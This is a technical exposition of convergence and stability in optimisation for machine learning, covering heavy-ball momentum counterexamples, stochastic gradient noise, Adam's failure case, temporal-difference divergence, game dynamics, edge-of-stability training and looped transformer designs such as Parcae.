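The gradient is continuous, the curvature is always 1 or 25, and the only minimum is at 0. The heavy-ball method, started at rest from 3.3, approaches a cycle through 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12, where the losses are 5.2, 40.6 and 41.2. The cycle attracts nearby trajectories, so the method returns to it after small errors.

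The spectral radius of the Jacobian is exactly 2/3 wherever the Jacobian exists, yet the process does not converge, as in the counterexamples to the Markus–Yamabe conjecture. The Jacobians for curvatures 1 and 25 do not both shrink distances in any common norm, because alternating between them multiplies some vectors by about 2.6 every two steps. Gradient descent avoids this problem because its Jacobians all shrink Euclidean distance. Lessard and colleagues prove that its convergence rate holds even if the loss function changes at every step, provided each loss function meets the same curvature bounds relative to a common minimum.

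The counterexample for heavy-ball with Polyak's parameters came from a search for a convergence certificate. The method replaces the gradient with quadratic inequalities that every gradient in the class satisfies, then searches by computer for a single quadratic Lyapunov function that works for all of those gradients. For heavy-ball, the search succeeded only up to a condition number (the ratio of largest to smallest curvature) of about 18, so the place to look for a counterexample was above that ratio.

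In *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics*, Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč (2026) confirm that the limit is real. They prove that the method with these parameters converges for every loss in the class exactly when the condition number is below 9 + 4√5, about 17.9, a threshold they credit Badithela and Seiler with identifying. Above this threshold, some losses make the distance from the minimum grow exponentially, and the worst-case growth factor approaches 1.71 per step as the condition number increases.

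Other parameters restore convergence but lose most of the speed. *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* (Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for large condition numbers κ, any fixed parameters that keep heavy-ball's accelerated rate on quadratics make it cycle on some other convex loss, even with a single weight. Earlier work had shown this for two or more weights. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč report a result by Hernanz that the best worst-case factor per step is about 1 − 8/κ in two or more dimensions. At κ = 10,000 that is 0.9992, compared with 0.9998 for gradient descent and 0.98 for heavy-ball on quadratics. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, produced the mathematical arguments in *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (2026), which addresses the same question.

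### Noisy gradients and stochastic approximation

Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. If the estimate is right on average and its error has variance σ², the descent lemma holds only in expectation and has an extra term:

expected next loss ≤ f(w) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(w)‖² + ½Lη²σ².

Near a minimum, the gradient is small and the noise in stochastic gradient descent dominates, so the loss can rise on average. With a constant learning rate η, the weights keep moving around the minimum. For the loss ½x² and gradient noise with variance 1, the long-run variance of x is η/(2 − η).

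| Learning rate η | Typical long-run distance from the minimum | Steps to halve the initial distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.22–0.23 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 693 |

Errors proportional to the gradient vanish at the minimum, but they can still cause instability if the learning rate is close to its limit. Lessard and colleagues found that with the learning rate that is fastest in the worst case, 2/(L + μ), where μ is now the smallest curvature, errors of 1% can destabilise gradient descent once L exceeds 100μ. Multiplying the gradient by 1.01 has the same effect as raising the largest curvature from L to 1.01L, which puts the learning rate above its limit. A learning rate of 1/L leaves a wide margin for such errors.

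If the learning rate shrinks at the right speed, the remaining noise disappears. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave the standard conditions in 1951: the learning rates must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. Without the first condition, the weights may stop short of the minimum, as in the earlier example with learning rates 1/(t + 2)². The second condition keeps the total variance of the noise finite. On the loss ½x² with learning rates 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the state after t steps equals minus the average of the first t noise terms. Its typical size is σ/√t, or σ/100 after 10,000 steps.

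For more general losses, the usual proof uses the ODE method, which compares the algorithm with the differential equation dw/dt = −∇f(w). Suppose a clock advances by the learning rate ηₜ at step t. As the learning rates shrink, the algorithm takes more steps per unit of clock time, and the noise in those steps averages out. The algorithm's path over any fixed stretch of clock time therefore approaches a solution of the equation. If a Lyapunov function guarantees that these solutions converge, the algorithm converges to the same points under mild further conditions.

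The method assumes that the weights stay bounded, which needs its own proof. For the loss x⁴, every solution of the differential equation converges to 0. But with learning rates 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, gradient descent without noise goes from 3 to −105 and then to 2.3 million, because the first few steps are too large for the equation to describe.

### Adam's counterexample

Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of recent squared gradients. This division gives each weight its own effective learning rate. At each step v becomes β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², where g is the latest gradient. Because v depends on the same gradients it rescales, the average step may no longer point downhill.

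Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar published a one-weight counterexample in 2018. The weight x must stay between −1 and 1, and the gradient repeats the pattern C, −1, −1 with C > 2. The average gradient is positive, so the best choice is x = −1. They set β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) and switch off Adam's momentum. For C = 3, β₂ is 0.1, and after a few rounds each cycle looks like this:

| Gradient | v after the update | Change in x |
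| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05η |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76η |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97η |

The large gradient raises v and so shrinks its own step, but v has dropped again by the time the small gradients arrive. As a result, x moves by a net +0.68η per cycle and goes to 1, the worst permitted value. Learning rates that shrink like 1/√t do not prevent this, because they rescale all three movements almost equally.

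With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, v stays near 3.7 throughout the cycle and x moves in the right direction. But Reddi and his co-authors prove that for any fixed β₂ and momentum constant β₁ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual defaults, Adam fails on some convex problem. Their modified algorithm, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far. In the example, this makes the steps proportional to the gradients once v has peaked, and x goes to −1.

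### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method, estimates the future reward from each state of an environment. It adjusts each estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The target therefore depends on the weights being trained.

In the classic one-weight example of divergence, the estimates for two environment states are w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so w = 0 is exactly right. Suppose training uses only the transition from the first state to the second. The target for w is then 2γw, and the update is

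w → w + η(2γw − w) = (1 + η(2γ − 1))w.

For γ > ½, the multiplier is above 1 and w diverges from any nonzero start. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, w grows by 8% a step, or about 2,200-fold in 100 steps. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth, since the corresponding differential equation, dw/dt = (2γ − 1)w, is unstable.

The update resembles gradient descent on the squared error ½(2γw − w)², but it treats the target as a constant when taking the derivative. Differentiating the target too would give the multiplier 1 − η(2γ − 1)², or 0.936 with the same numbers.

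The choice of training data matters too. Suppose the second state always ends the episode and training also uses that transition. Its target is 0, so the update multiplies w by 1 − 4η, and each full episode multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648. In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved convergence for estimates that are linear in the weights, provided that training visits states as often as the policy under evaluation does and the learning rates shrink suitably. Their proof relies on a contraction in a distance that weights each state by how often the policy visits it. When the data come from another policy, the state frequencies in the data no longer match those weights.

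### Two players with opposite goals

Suppose one player chooses x to minimise the product xy while another chooses y to maximise it. The only point where neither can gain by changing alone is (0, 0). If both follow their own gradients in continuous time, then dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, so x² + y² stays constant and the players circle the origin forever.

With finite steps, simultaneous gradient descent in x and ascent in y on f(x, y) = xy gives the updates x → x − ηy and y → y + ηx. The Jacobian has eigenvalues 1 ± iη, so each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²), which exceeds 1 for every positive learning rate. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps. The descent lemma doesn't apply because no single loss falls for both players, and each player's step changes the other's loss.

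In the extragradient method, both players compute a trial step, then move from the original point using the gradients at the trial point. Each update multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below 1 for every step size η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per update.

### Is there a rule that works for every game?

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues asked whether any learning rule could converge to Nash equilibria in all games. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and strategies may be random mixtures of actions. Milionis and colleagues considered every rule that changes the players' mixed strategies continuously, without randomness or memory of past play, and gave a two-player game with three actions per player in which no such rule converges to the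 equilibria in a certain strong sense.

Milionis and colleagues base their definition on chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if a trajectory starting there can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Charles Conley proved that every such rule has a Lyapunov function that decreases everywhere outside the chain recurrent states and is constant on each connected group of them. The definition requires the chain recurrent states to be exactly the Nash equilibria.

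In their game, the equilibria form a closed loop inside a solid four-dimensional space of strategies, where the loop can shrink continuously to a point. If the rule eventually brought every state into a thin tube around the loop and kept it there, applying the rule at every stage of the shrinking would shrink the loop to a point inside the tube. This is impossible because the loop goes once around the tube's hole.

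The theorem excludes only rules with a Lyapunov function that takes one value on the whole loop, so the abstract overstates the result when it says that some starting points never reach an equilibrium under any rule. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it converges from every start in every game. The theorem also relies on a degenerate game, whose loop of equilibria depends on exact ties between payoffs. Milionis and colleagues themselves show that suitable rules exist for every nondegenerate game.

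The impossibility result extends to approximate equilibria, where it covers a set of games with positive volume. However, for approximate equilibria the definition requires every one of them to be chain recurrent. A rule that takes all players to one exact equilibrium therefore fails the definition, even though it would suffice if the only goal were for the players to settle.

Moving straight towards an equilibrium requires knowing where it is, and finding one is a hard computational problem. Biggar and colleagues therefore require a rule whose next step is easy to compute in every game. They prove that such a rule cannot also have an easily computed Lyapunov function unless two complexity classes, PPAD and CLS, are equal, which most researchers doubt. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. An easily computed Lyapunov function would turn that task into a local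 search in which every step improves a score that is easy to check, placing all of PPAD in CLS. It is still unknown whether an easily computed rule could converge without such a function.

### An attempt at a single theorem

In *Analytic and Variational Stability of Deep Learning Systems*, Katende (2025) proposes one theorem that covers activations, weights and optimiser together. Let X be the final layer's activations and θ the weights. The theorem states that small disturbances to the input, the initial weights or the updates have bounded effects across layers and training steps if and only if some energy function meets two conditions. The function must be bounded above and below by multiples of ‖X‖² + ‖θ‖², and it must fall at each training step by at least γ(‖X‖² + ‖θ‖²), where γ is a positive constant, apart from a term due to the disturbances.

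The two properties are not equivalent. Without disturbances, the second property forces all the weights to zero. Gradient descent on ½(θ − 1)² with η = 0.5 halves every disturbance at each step, but it converges to 1 and stays there, so the energy cannot keep falling. Measuring the energy from the trained weights would fix this example, but the continuous-time xy game would still be a counterexample. Observed at regular intervals, the game is a rotation, so disturbances never grow. But the state keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began, so no energy of the required kind can fall at every step.

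Katende's applications have more direct proofs, which rely mainly on extra assumptions. For feedforward networks, Katende assumes that every layer's weight matrix has spectral norm at most some ρ < 1. With ρ = 0.9 and 50 layers, the difference between any two inputs shrinks to at most about 0.5% of its original size, so the output retains little information about the input. For residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input, Katende assumes that every added term pulls states together at a minimum rate.

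For stochastic gradient descent, Katende assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with every curvature at least some μ > 0. The resulting limit on the learning rate is at most 2μ/L², where L is the largest curvature. For curvatures between 1 and 25, this is 0.0032, while the descent lemma allows any rate below 0.08. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, so the result does not cover ordinary neural networks, whose losses usually have many.

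## Deep networks train where the classical stability condition fails

Fitting m training examples exactly, with one output each, imposes m equations on a network's n weights. If n is larger than m, the solutions typically form a set with n − m dimensions. The loss stays at zero along that set, so the Hessian H has n − m zero eigenvalues there, and the Jacobian of gradient descent, I − ηH, has n − m eigenvalues equal to 1. Its spectral radius is at least 1 for every learning rate η, so no minimum in the set can pass the strict test.

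### A curve of minima

The two-weight loss from the previous section is ½(xy − 1)², where x and y are the weights. Its minima form the hyperbola xy = 1. At each minimum, the Hessian has eigenvalues x² + y² and 0, so the sharpness is x² + y² and the Jacobian has eigenvalues 1 − η(x² + y²) and 1. If the sharpness is below 2/η, the minimum is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small push across the curve dies out but a push along it is permanent.

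One can recover a strict test by following the error r = xy − 1 instead of the weights. A gradient step changes it to

r(1 − η(x² + y²) + η²r(1 + r)),

and near a minimum the bracket is close to 1 − η(x² + y²). The error therefore shrinks when the sharpness is below 2/η, even though the weights may end up at any of many nearby minima. So flat directions alone do not rule out a convergence proof. The proof also needs the sharpness to stay below 2/η, and in ordinary training it does not.

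### Sharpness rises to the threshold

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set and measured the sharpness during training (*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, 2021). They trained each of eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with squared loss and again with cross-entropy loss, using 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They also trained a Transformer on text, and three standard image networks (a ResNet and two VGGs) on all of CIFAR-10.

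While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, a pattern called progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it stopped rising and hovered at or just above that value. The loss then went up and down over short stretches but kept falling over long ones. This regime is called the edge of stability. In one run with η = 0.01, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction when the sharpness passed 2/η = 200. The loss spiked about 215 steps later and then resumed its uneven fall.

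A further experiment indicates that the learning rate determines where the sharpness stops rising. With η = 2/200, the sharpness levelled off near 200. When Cohen and colleagues cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

Choosing η small enough to avoid the edge can make training much slower. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of a VGG rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout, and training would then take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, training took 329 steps. Training was also slower with η set to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which maximises the decrease guaranteed by the descent lemma, than with η fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness.

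However, shallow or wide networks, and networks trained on easy datasets, may show little sharpening, so small learning rates can be practical for them. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness often drops near the end of training because the loss curves less as the network's predictions become more confident.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

By the quadratic approximation, training should diverge soon after the sharpness passes 2/η. The two-weight loss shows what prevents this. A gradient step replaces x with x − ηry and y with y − ηrx. If one squares the new weights and subtracts, the cross terms cancel and leave

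(1 − η²r²)(x² − y²).

Each step shrinks the imbalance |x² − y²| if the error r is nonzero and |r| < √2/η. The sharpness at a minimum is √((x² − y²)² + 4), so minima with less imbalance are flatter.

Take η = 0.2, for which the threshold is 10, and start at (3.5, 0.3), next to a minimum with sharpness 12.3.

| Step | Error r | x² − y² | Sharpness of the minimum with this imbalance | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
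| 0 | 0.05 | 12.16 | 12.3 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 12.14 | 12.3 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 11.71 | 11.9 | 0.49 |
| 11 | −1.97 | 9.19 | 9.4 | 1.94 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 6.64 | 6.9 | 0.094 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 6.58 | 6.9 | 0.002 |

The error changes sign at every step. It grows until the imbalance has fallen far enough, then shrinks to zero as the weights converge to about (2.59, 0.39). The loss rises about 1,500-fold along the way, so it cannot be a Lyapunov function here. The imbalance falls at every step, as a Lyapunov function would, but this does not guarantee that the weights stay bounded. Training that starts at (5, 0.21), next to a minimum with sharpness 25, diverges because the error grows too fast.

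Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived the same feedback for general losses. Let u be the direction of largest curvature, S the sharpness, and q the displacement along u from a central path. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L + qSu + ½q²∇S.

The middle term changes sign with q and averages out over the oscillation. The last term has the same sign on both sides, because it depends on q², so a gradient step always moves the weights towards lower sharpness. If e is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, each step changes the two quantities to roughly

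q → −(1 + ηe)q,  e → e + η(α − ½βq²).

Here α is the rate at which the ordinary gradient raises the sharpness, and β is ‖∇S‖². The sharpness rises while q is small, q grows once e is positive, and the sharpness falls once q² exceeds 2α/β. When e becomes negative, q shrinks and the cycle starts again.

Damian and colleagues also found a conserved quantity for the continuous-time version of these equations. With z = βq²/(2α), it is

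(z − log z − 1) + e²/α,

which is zero at the equilibrium q² = 2α/β, e = 0 and positive elsewhere. It works as a Lyapunov function that never rises but never falls either, so the equilibrium is stable and the cycles go on forever. With finite steps, the simplified equations have multipliers 1 ± iη√(2α) at the equilibrium, slightly above 1 in absolute value, so the cycles slowly widen.

In real networks the cycles often shrink instead. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, reproduce this in a linear network with one neuron per layer, and say the reason is not well understood. In their model, when the sharpness drops depends on the computer's numerical precision, and higher precision can make the loss blow up. The equations above suggest that this happens because a smaller initial displacement gives the sharpness longer to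 climb before the oscillation can reduce it, which makes the cycle larger.

*Self-Stabilization* proves that gradient descent stays close to a reference trajectory that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes that α stays positive and that only one eigenvalue of the Hessian is near the threshold. The result covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, too few to prove convergence. In practice, several eigenvalues often reach 2/η one after another, and the motion then becomes much more erratic.

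### Can an averaged loss serve as a Lyapunov function?

In their work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues average out the oscillation and describe only the path that remains. For one unstable direction, the central flow is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average of q². They choose σ² so that the sharpness stays exactly at 2/η while the ordinary gradient would raise it. The flow then follows the negative gradient with the component that would raise the sharpness removed. Below the threshold σ² is zero, and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

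The loss never rises along the central flow, because its rate of change is −η times the squared length of what remains of the gradient. The loss is therefore a weak Lyapunov function for the flow, meaning that its rate of change is ≤ 0 rather than < 0. The flow may stop at a point where the loss could fall further only if the sharpness rose.

The smoothed training curve averages the loss over the oscillating weights, where the loss is higher than on the central path. Cohen and colleagues predict this average as the loss on the central path plus σ²/η. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and an oscillation of typical size σ = 0.01, the extra term is 0.01. This term can grow while the loss on the central path falls, for instance when the sharpness first reaches the threshold, so the smoothed curve is not guaranteed to fall.

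Using the central flow as a certificate for gradient descent would require a bound on the distance between the two. The evidence that they stay close is strong but mostly experimental. For a small vision Transformer trained with η = 0.01, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights while one and then more eigenvalues reached 200, whereas ordinary gradient flow drifted away. The central flow is less accurate at larger learning rates and after large loss spikes. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* derives the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent, but its method does not bound the error. The derivation by Cohen and colleagues imposes the cap on the sharpness because experiments show it, so the flow cannot be used to prove that training respects the cap.

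### Where the threshold comes from

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, looks for a reason why training goes to 2/η at all. Let dₖ be the movement of the weights at step k and cₖ a weighted average of the curvature along that movement. An exact expansion of the loss, added up over K steps, gives

Σ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − cₖ) = 2(L(w₀) − L(w_K)).

The right-hand side cannot exceed twice the largest possible fall in the loss. If the sum of the squared step lengths on the left keeps growing, the curvature must come close to 2/η at some steps. Suppose η = 0.01 and the loss can fall by at most 2.5. If the squared step lengths add up to 0.1, the curvature must be at least 150 at some step. If they add up to 0.02, the bound is −50, which is too low to be useful.

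This is the descent lemma's argument in reverse. If the curvature stays well below 2/η, the total movement is limited, so a run that keeps moving must encounter curvature near 2/η. The abstract describes this forcing as happening "from arbitrary initialization", but a run that settles early need not encounter such curvature. The identity also does not explain progressive sharpening.

Other work proves convergence from starting points beyond the threshold. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, considers losses of the form l(xy), where l is a smooth function with a minimum at z* and positive curvature there. The condition is

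3(l‴)² − l⁗l″ > 0 at z*.

Gan proves that, for small enough η, gradient descent then converges from starting points near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. The product xy behaves almost as it would under gradient descent on l with learning rate η(x² + y²). It first settles into a bounded oscillation between two values. Meanwhile, x² − y² shrinks by an exact factor at each step, as in the example above, which slowly lowers the sharpness. The oscillation gets smaller as the sharpness approaches 2/η. If the starting sharpness was far enough above 2/η, training ends with the sharpness just below 2/η, by a gap roughly proportional to η.

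Binary cross-entropy meets the condition when the target probability is strictly between 0 and 1, but the squared loss fails it because its third and fourth derivatives are zero, which makes the left-hand side 0. With the squared loss, the oscillation has no small stable size to settle into, so the run in the table overshot the threshold and ended at 6.9 instead of near 10. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks also often end with such a gap, whereas deep networks end just below 2/η. Gan's theorems all concern two weights, so they show a possible mechanism for deep networks but do not prove convergence.

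### Random batches and Lyapunov exponents

With gradients from small random batches, the sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this by adding noise to the equation for q. Each step adds η²σᵤ² to the average of q², where σᵤ² is now the variance of the gradient noise along u. For the sharpness to hold steady, the average of q² must still equal 2α/β, so the multiplier (1 + ηe)² has to be below 1 to remove what the noise adds. Solving for e gives a sharpness of about

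2/η − ηβσᵤ²/(4α).

Halving the batch size roughly doubles the noise variance, and it also roughly doubles the gap if α and β stay the same. The derivation treats q and e as independent, and the accompanying theorem covers only a limited number of steps. Liao and colleagues report that measured gaps agree with the formula for several kinds of network on CIFAR-10. A related quantity, the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, does reach 2/η under random batches.

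At a minimum that fits every training example exactly, the noise in stochastic gradient descent vanishes because each example's gradient is zero. The largest Lyapunov exponent, the typical growth rate of small disturbances, can then serve as a stability test. It must be measured in directions that leave the set of minima, since disturbances along the set neither grow nor shrink. Dennis Chemnitz and Maximilian Engel proved in 2024 that the sign of such an exponent determines whether stochastic gradient descent can settle at a given minimum.

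An example with one weight and two training examples shows how this test differs from the sharpness test. The losses are ½aw² and ½bw², η = 0.1, and each step uses one of the two losses, chosen by a coin flip. Full-batch gradient descent is stable only if the average curvature is below 20.

| Curvatures a and b | Full-batch multiplier | Multipliers with random picks | Lyapunov exponent | Growth of the average of w² per step |
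| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 30 | −0.5 | 1 and −2 | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| 5 and 29 | −0.7 | 0.5 and −1.9 | −0.03 | 1.93 |
| 9 and 33 | −1.1 | 0.1 and −2.3 | −0.73 | 2.65 |

With curvatures 0 and 30, the minimum attracts full-batch gradient descent but repels stochastic gradient descent. With curvatures 9 and 33, it repels the full-batch method and attracts the stochastic one. The average of w² grows in all three cases, even where the exponent is negative. An older criterion, stability in expectation, is based on averages of this kind and would classify all three minima as unstable.

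### Momentum and adaptive optimisers

The heavy-ball method with momentum β is stable on a quadratic loss up to a sharpness of (2 + 2β)/η, and in the 2021 experiments the sharpness again rose to the threshold and levelled off there. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared ten optimisers of this type on CIFAR-10 over a wide range of learning rates. It rescaled each learning rate by the total weight that the optimiser eventually gives to one gradient, which is 1/(1 − β) for heavy-ball. After this rescaling, the curves of sharpness against learning rate nearly coincided until each optimiser approached its own threshold. In these runs, the sharpness rose in a way determined by the network and data until it reached a limit set by the optimiser.

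For Adam, the relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, which accounts for how Adam rescales each weight's step. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, 2022) reports that this eigenvalue typically settles at 38/η with the usual momentum of 0.9. The heavy-ball formula gives a threshold of 3.8/η for β = 0.9, but Adam multiplies each new gradient by 0.1 in its momentum average, which raises the threshold tenfold. The ordinary sharpness has no such limit, because Adam can enter regions of higher curvature and compensate by rescaling its steps.

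*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends central flows to heavy-ball, Adam and AdamW, a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights. In the paper's experiments, the flows track the actual weights through the transition to the edge of stability.

### Very wide networks

Classical convergence proofs do apply to some networks if they are wide enough. Let r be the list of errors on the training examples and G the matrix of derivatives of the predictions with respect to the weights. A gradient step on ½‖r‖² changes the errors to approximately (I − ηK)r, where K = GGᵀ. If all eigenvalues of K stay between a positive constant and a limit below 2/η, then ‖r‖² is a Lyapunov function and the loss converges to zero geometrically. The flat directions don't affect this argument, because K describes changes in the predictions, not in the weights.

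The hard part is showing that K hardly changes during training. Width helps because each weight has to move less when there are more of them, as a wider version of the two-weight example shows. Let the prediction be (x₁y₁ + … + xₘyₘ)/√m, with target 1. Then K is a single number, the sum of all the squared weights divided by m, and it equals the sharpness once the loss is zero. If the prediction starts at 0 and K at 2, gradient flow ends with K = √(4 + 4/m), which is 2.83 for m = 1, 2.01 for m = 100 and 2.0001 for m = 10,000.

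The early proofs required very wide networks. The 2018 proof by Simon Du and co-authors, for networks with one hidden layer, needs on the order of n⁶ hidden units for n training examples, or 10¹⁸ units for 1,000 examples, before further factors that depend on the data. In 2019, Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi reduced the requirement for such networks to roughly n² weights in total, or 2.5 billion for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Quynh Nguyen and Marco Mondelli showed in 2020 that, under suitable conditions on the starting weights, a deep network needs only one layer of width n, followed by layers that do not widen.

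Proofs that keep K nearly constant apply to networks that behave almost like linear models with fixed features. The VGG whose sharpness rose about 350-fold was far from that regime. Sharpening weakened as Cohen and colleagues widened their networks, but Yoo and colleagues found that this trend may not hold for squared loss.

### Which minima training can settle in

The instability half of the spectral radius test still holds. Gradient descent can pass near a minimum with sharpness above 2/η but will not settle there, except from rare starting points that land on it exactly. For the two-weight loss with η = 0.2, the positive-weight minima where gradient descent can settle have x between 0.32 and 3.15. With η = 0.5, the range narrows to 0.52–1.93, and above η = 1 every minimum is unstable. A larger learning rate therefore restricts training to flatter minima, which helps explain why two runs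 that differ only in learning rate can end at different minima.

In the two-weight example, stability affects which weights training reaches but not what the trained network does. The minimum near (3.5, 0.29) is about six times as sharp as the one at (1, 1), but at every minimum the network computes the same function, which multiplies the input by 1.

In larger networks, training at the edge of stability can affect behaviour. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network to tell cars from trucks and split each run in two when it reached the edge. One copy continued unchanged, and the other had its learning rate halved, which doubled its stability threshold and took it off the edge. They compared the copies at equal values of learning rate times steps. With squared loss, the copy at the edge was slower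 to learn typical images and images near the class boundary, but faster to learn images that the experimenters had mislabelled or shifted far from the rest of their class. With cross-entropy, it was faster only on the mislabelled images. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

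## Networks that apply the same layers repeatedly

A looped language model's weights stop changing when training ends, but each pass through its repeated block of layers still updates its hidden activations. These activations may or may not settle over repeated passes.

Looping adds computation without adding weights, and a developer can change the number of loops after training. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huginn, which loops a block of four layers, scores 58.5% on a common-sense test after 8 loops, 64.7% after 16 and 65.2% after 32. Other models get worse when they run for more loops than in training. If the activations converge to a fixed point, the prediction stops changing, so further loops don't make it worse.

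### Deep equilibrium models

In 2019, Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun proposed computing the resting state directly. The output of their deep equilibrium model is a fixed point h* of a layer F, so that h* = F(h*, x) for the input x. A root-finding algorithm searches for h*, and training uses the derivative of h* with respect to the weights θ:

dh*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian of F with respect to the state at h*. The formula needs only the fixed point itself, so memory use does not grow with the number of solver steps.

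A solver can find a fixed point that is unstable. The map h → 2h − 1 has a fixed point at 1, which Newton's method finds in one step, but applying the map repeatedly moves every other state away from it. Deep equilibrium models also tended to need more solver steps as training went on. In 2021 the same researchers added a penalty to the training loss equal to ‖J‖_F², the sum of the squared entries of J. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is never smaller than the spectral radius, so pushing it below 1 guarantees stability. The penalty takes little compute to estimate, because the squared length of Jv averages to ‖J‖_F² when the entries of v are independent standard normal variables.

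Several models from 2026 also solve for a fixed point. The models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) produce a draft output, then refine it until another step changes it very little. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes two more, one that stops looping when its state converges and one trained so that its stable fixed points correspond to solutions. Most looped language models instead run a chosen number of loops, and their designers try to keep the state under control through the structure of the block.

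### Parcae's constraint

One step of many looped models has the form

h → Āh + B̄e + R(h, e).

Here e is an embedding of the input, which the model adds again at every loop. The matrix Ā carries the old state forward, B̄ controls how the input enters, and R is the nonlinear contribution of the attention and feed-forward layers. *Parcae* drops R from the analysis and applies the linear test to the remaining terms, which requires ρ(Ā) < 1. Earlier designs did not ensure this. Models that add e to the state have Ā = I, so ρ(Ā) = 1, and models that combine the state and the input through a learned matrix leave Ā unconstrained.

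In the Parcae model, Ā is diagonal with entries exp(−Δᵢ exp(aᵢ)). Training adjusts aᵢ and the positive step sizes Δᵢ, but every entry stays strictly between 0 and 1. With aᵢ = 0 and Δᵢ = 0.1, for example, the entry is 0.905. Because Ā is diagonal, the linear part has no transient growth either.

*Parcae* compares three designs at five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. The unconstrained looped model trained successfully only at the lowest rate, a version that normalises the state did so at the two lowest, and the Parcae model did so at all five. In the unconstrained runs that diverged, the learned ρ(Ā) was 1 or more, while in those that converged it stayed below 1. The runs also had different learning rates, so this pattern alone does not show that a large ρ(Ā) caused the divergence. Stronger evidence is that a looped version of a 140-million-parameter Transformer diverged in training,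 but the same model trained normally once the researchers constrained Ā.

The constraint and some smaller changes also improved quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was up to 6.3% lower than in earlier looped models. A Parcae model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 28.4 on Core, an average over many benchmarks, while an ordinary Transformer of the same size trained on the same data scored 25.5. A Parcae model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1.

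These comparisons match parameters and data but not computation. Running the middle third of the layers eight times takes about 3.3 times as many layer applications as running every layer once. When training computation was equal, looping improved scores for two smaller model sizes by 1.2 and 2.0 points at the largest budgets tested, but the unlooped model did better at several lower budgets.

### What ρ(Ā) shows about the full update

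Dropping R changes the system, and the conclusion may not hold when R is restored. Four updates, each with a single number as the state and no input, show what can happen.

| Ā | R(h) | Full update | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2h | 1.1h | grows without limit from any nonzero start |
| 1.1 | −0.5h | 0.6h | converges to 0 |
| 0.5 | −3 tanh(2h) | 0.5h − 3 tanh(2h) | from almost every start, ends up alternating between about 2 and −2 |
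| 1.1 | −tanh(h/2) | 1.1h − tanh(h/2) | converges to 0 from starts between about −10 and 10, grows without limit from starts farther out |

The state diverges in the first row even though ρ(Ā) is below 1, and converges in the second even though ρ(Ā) is above 1. So ρ(Ā) < 1 is neither sufficient nor necessary for the full map to converge.
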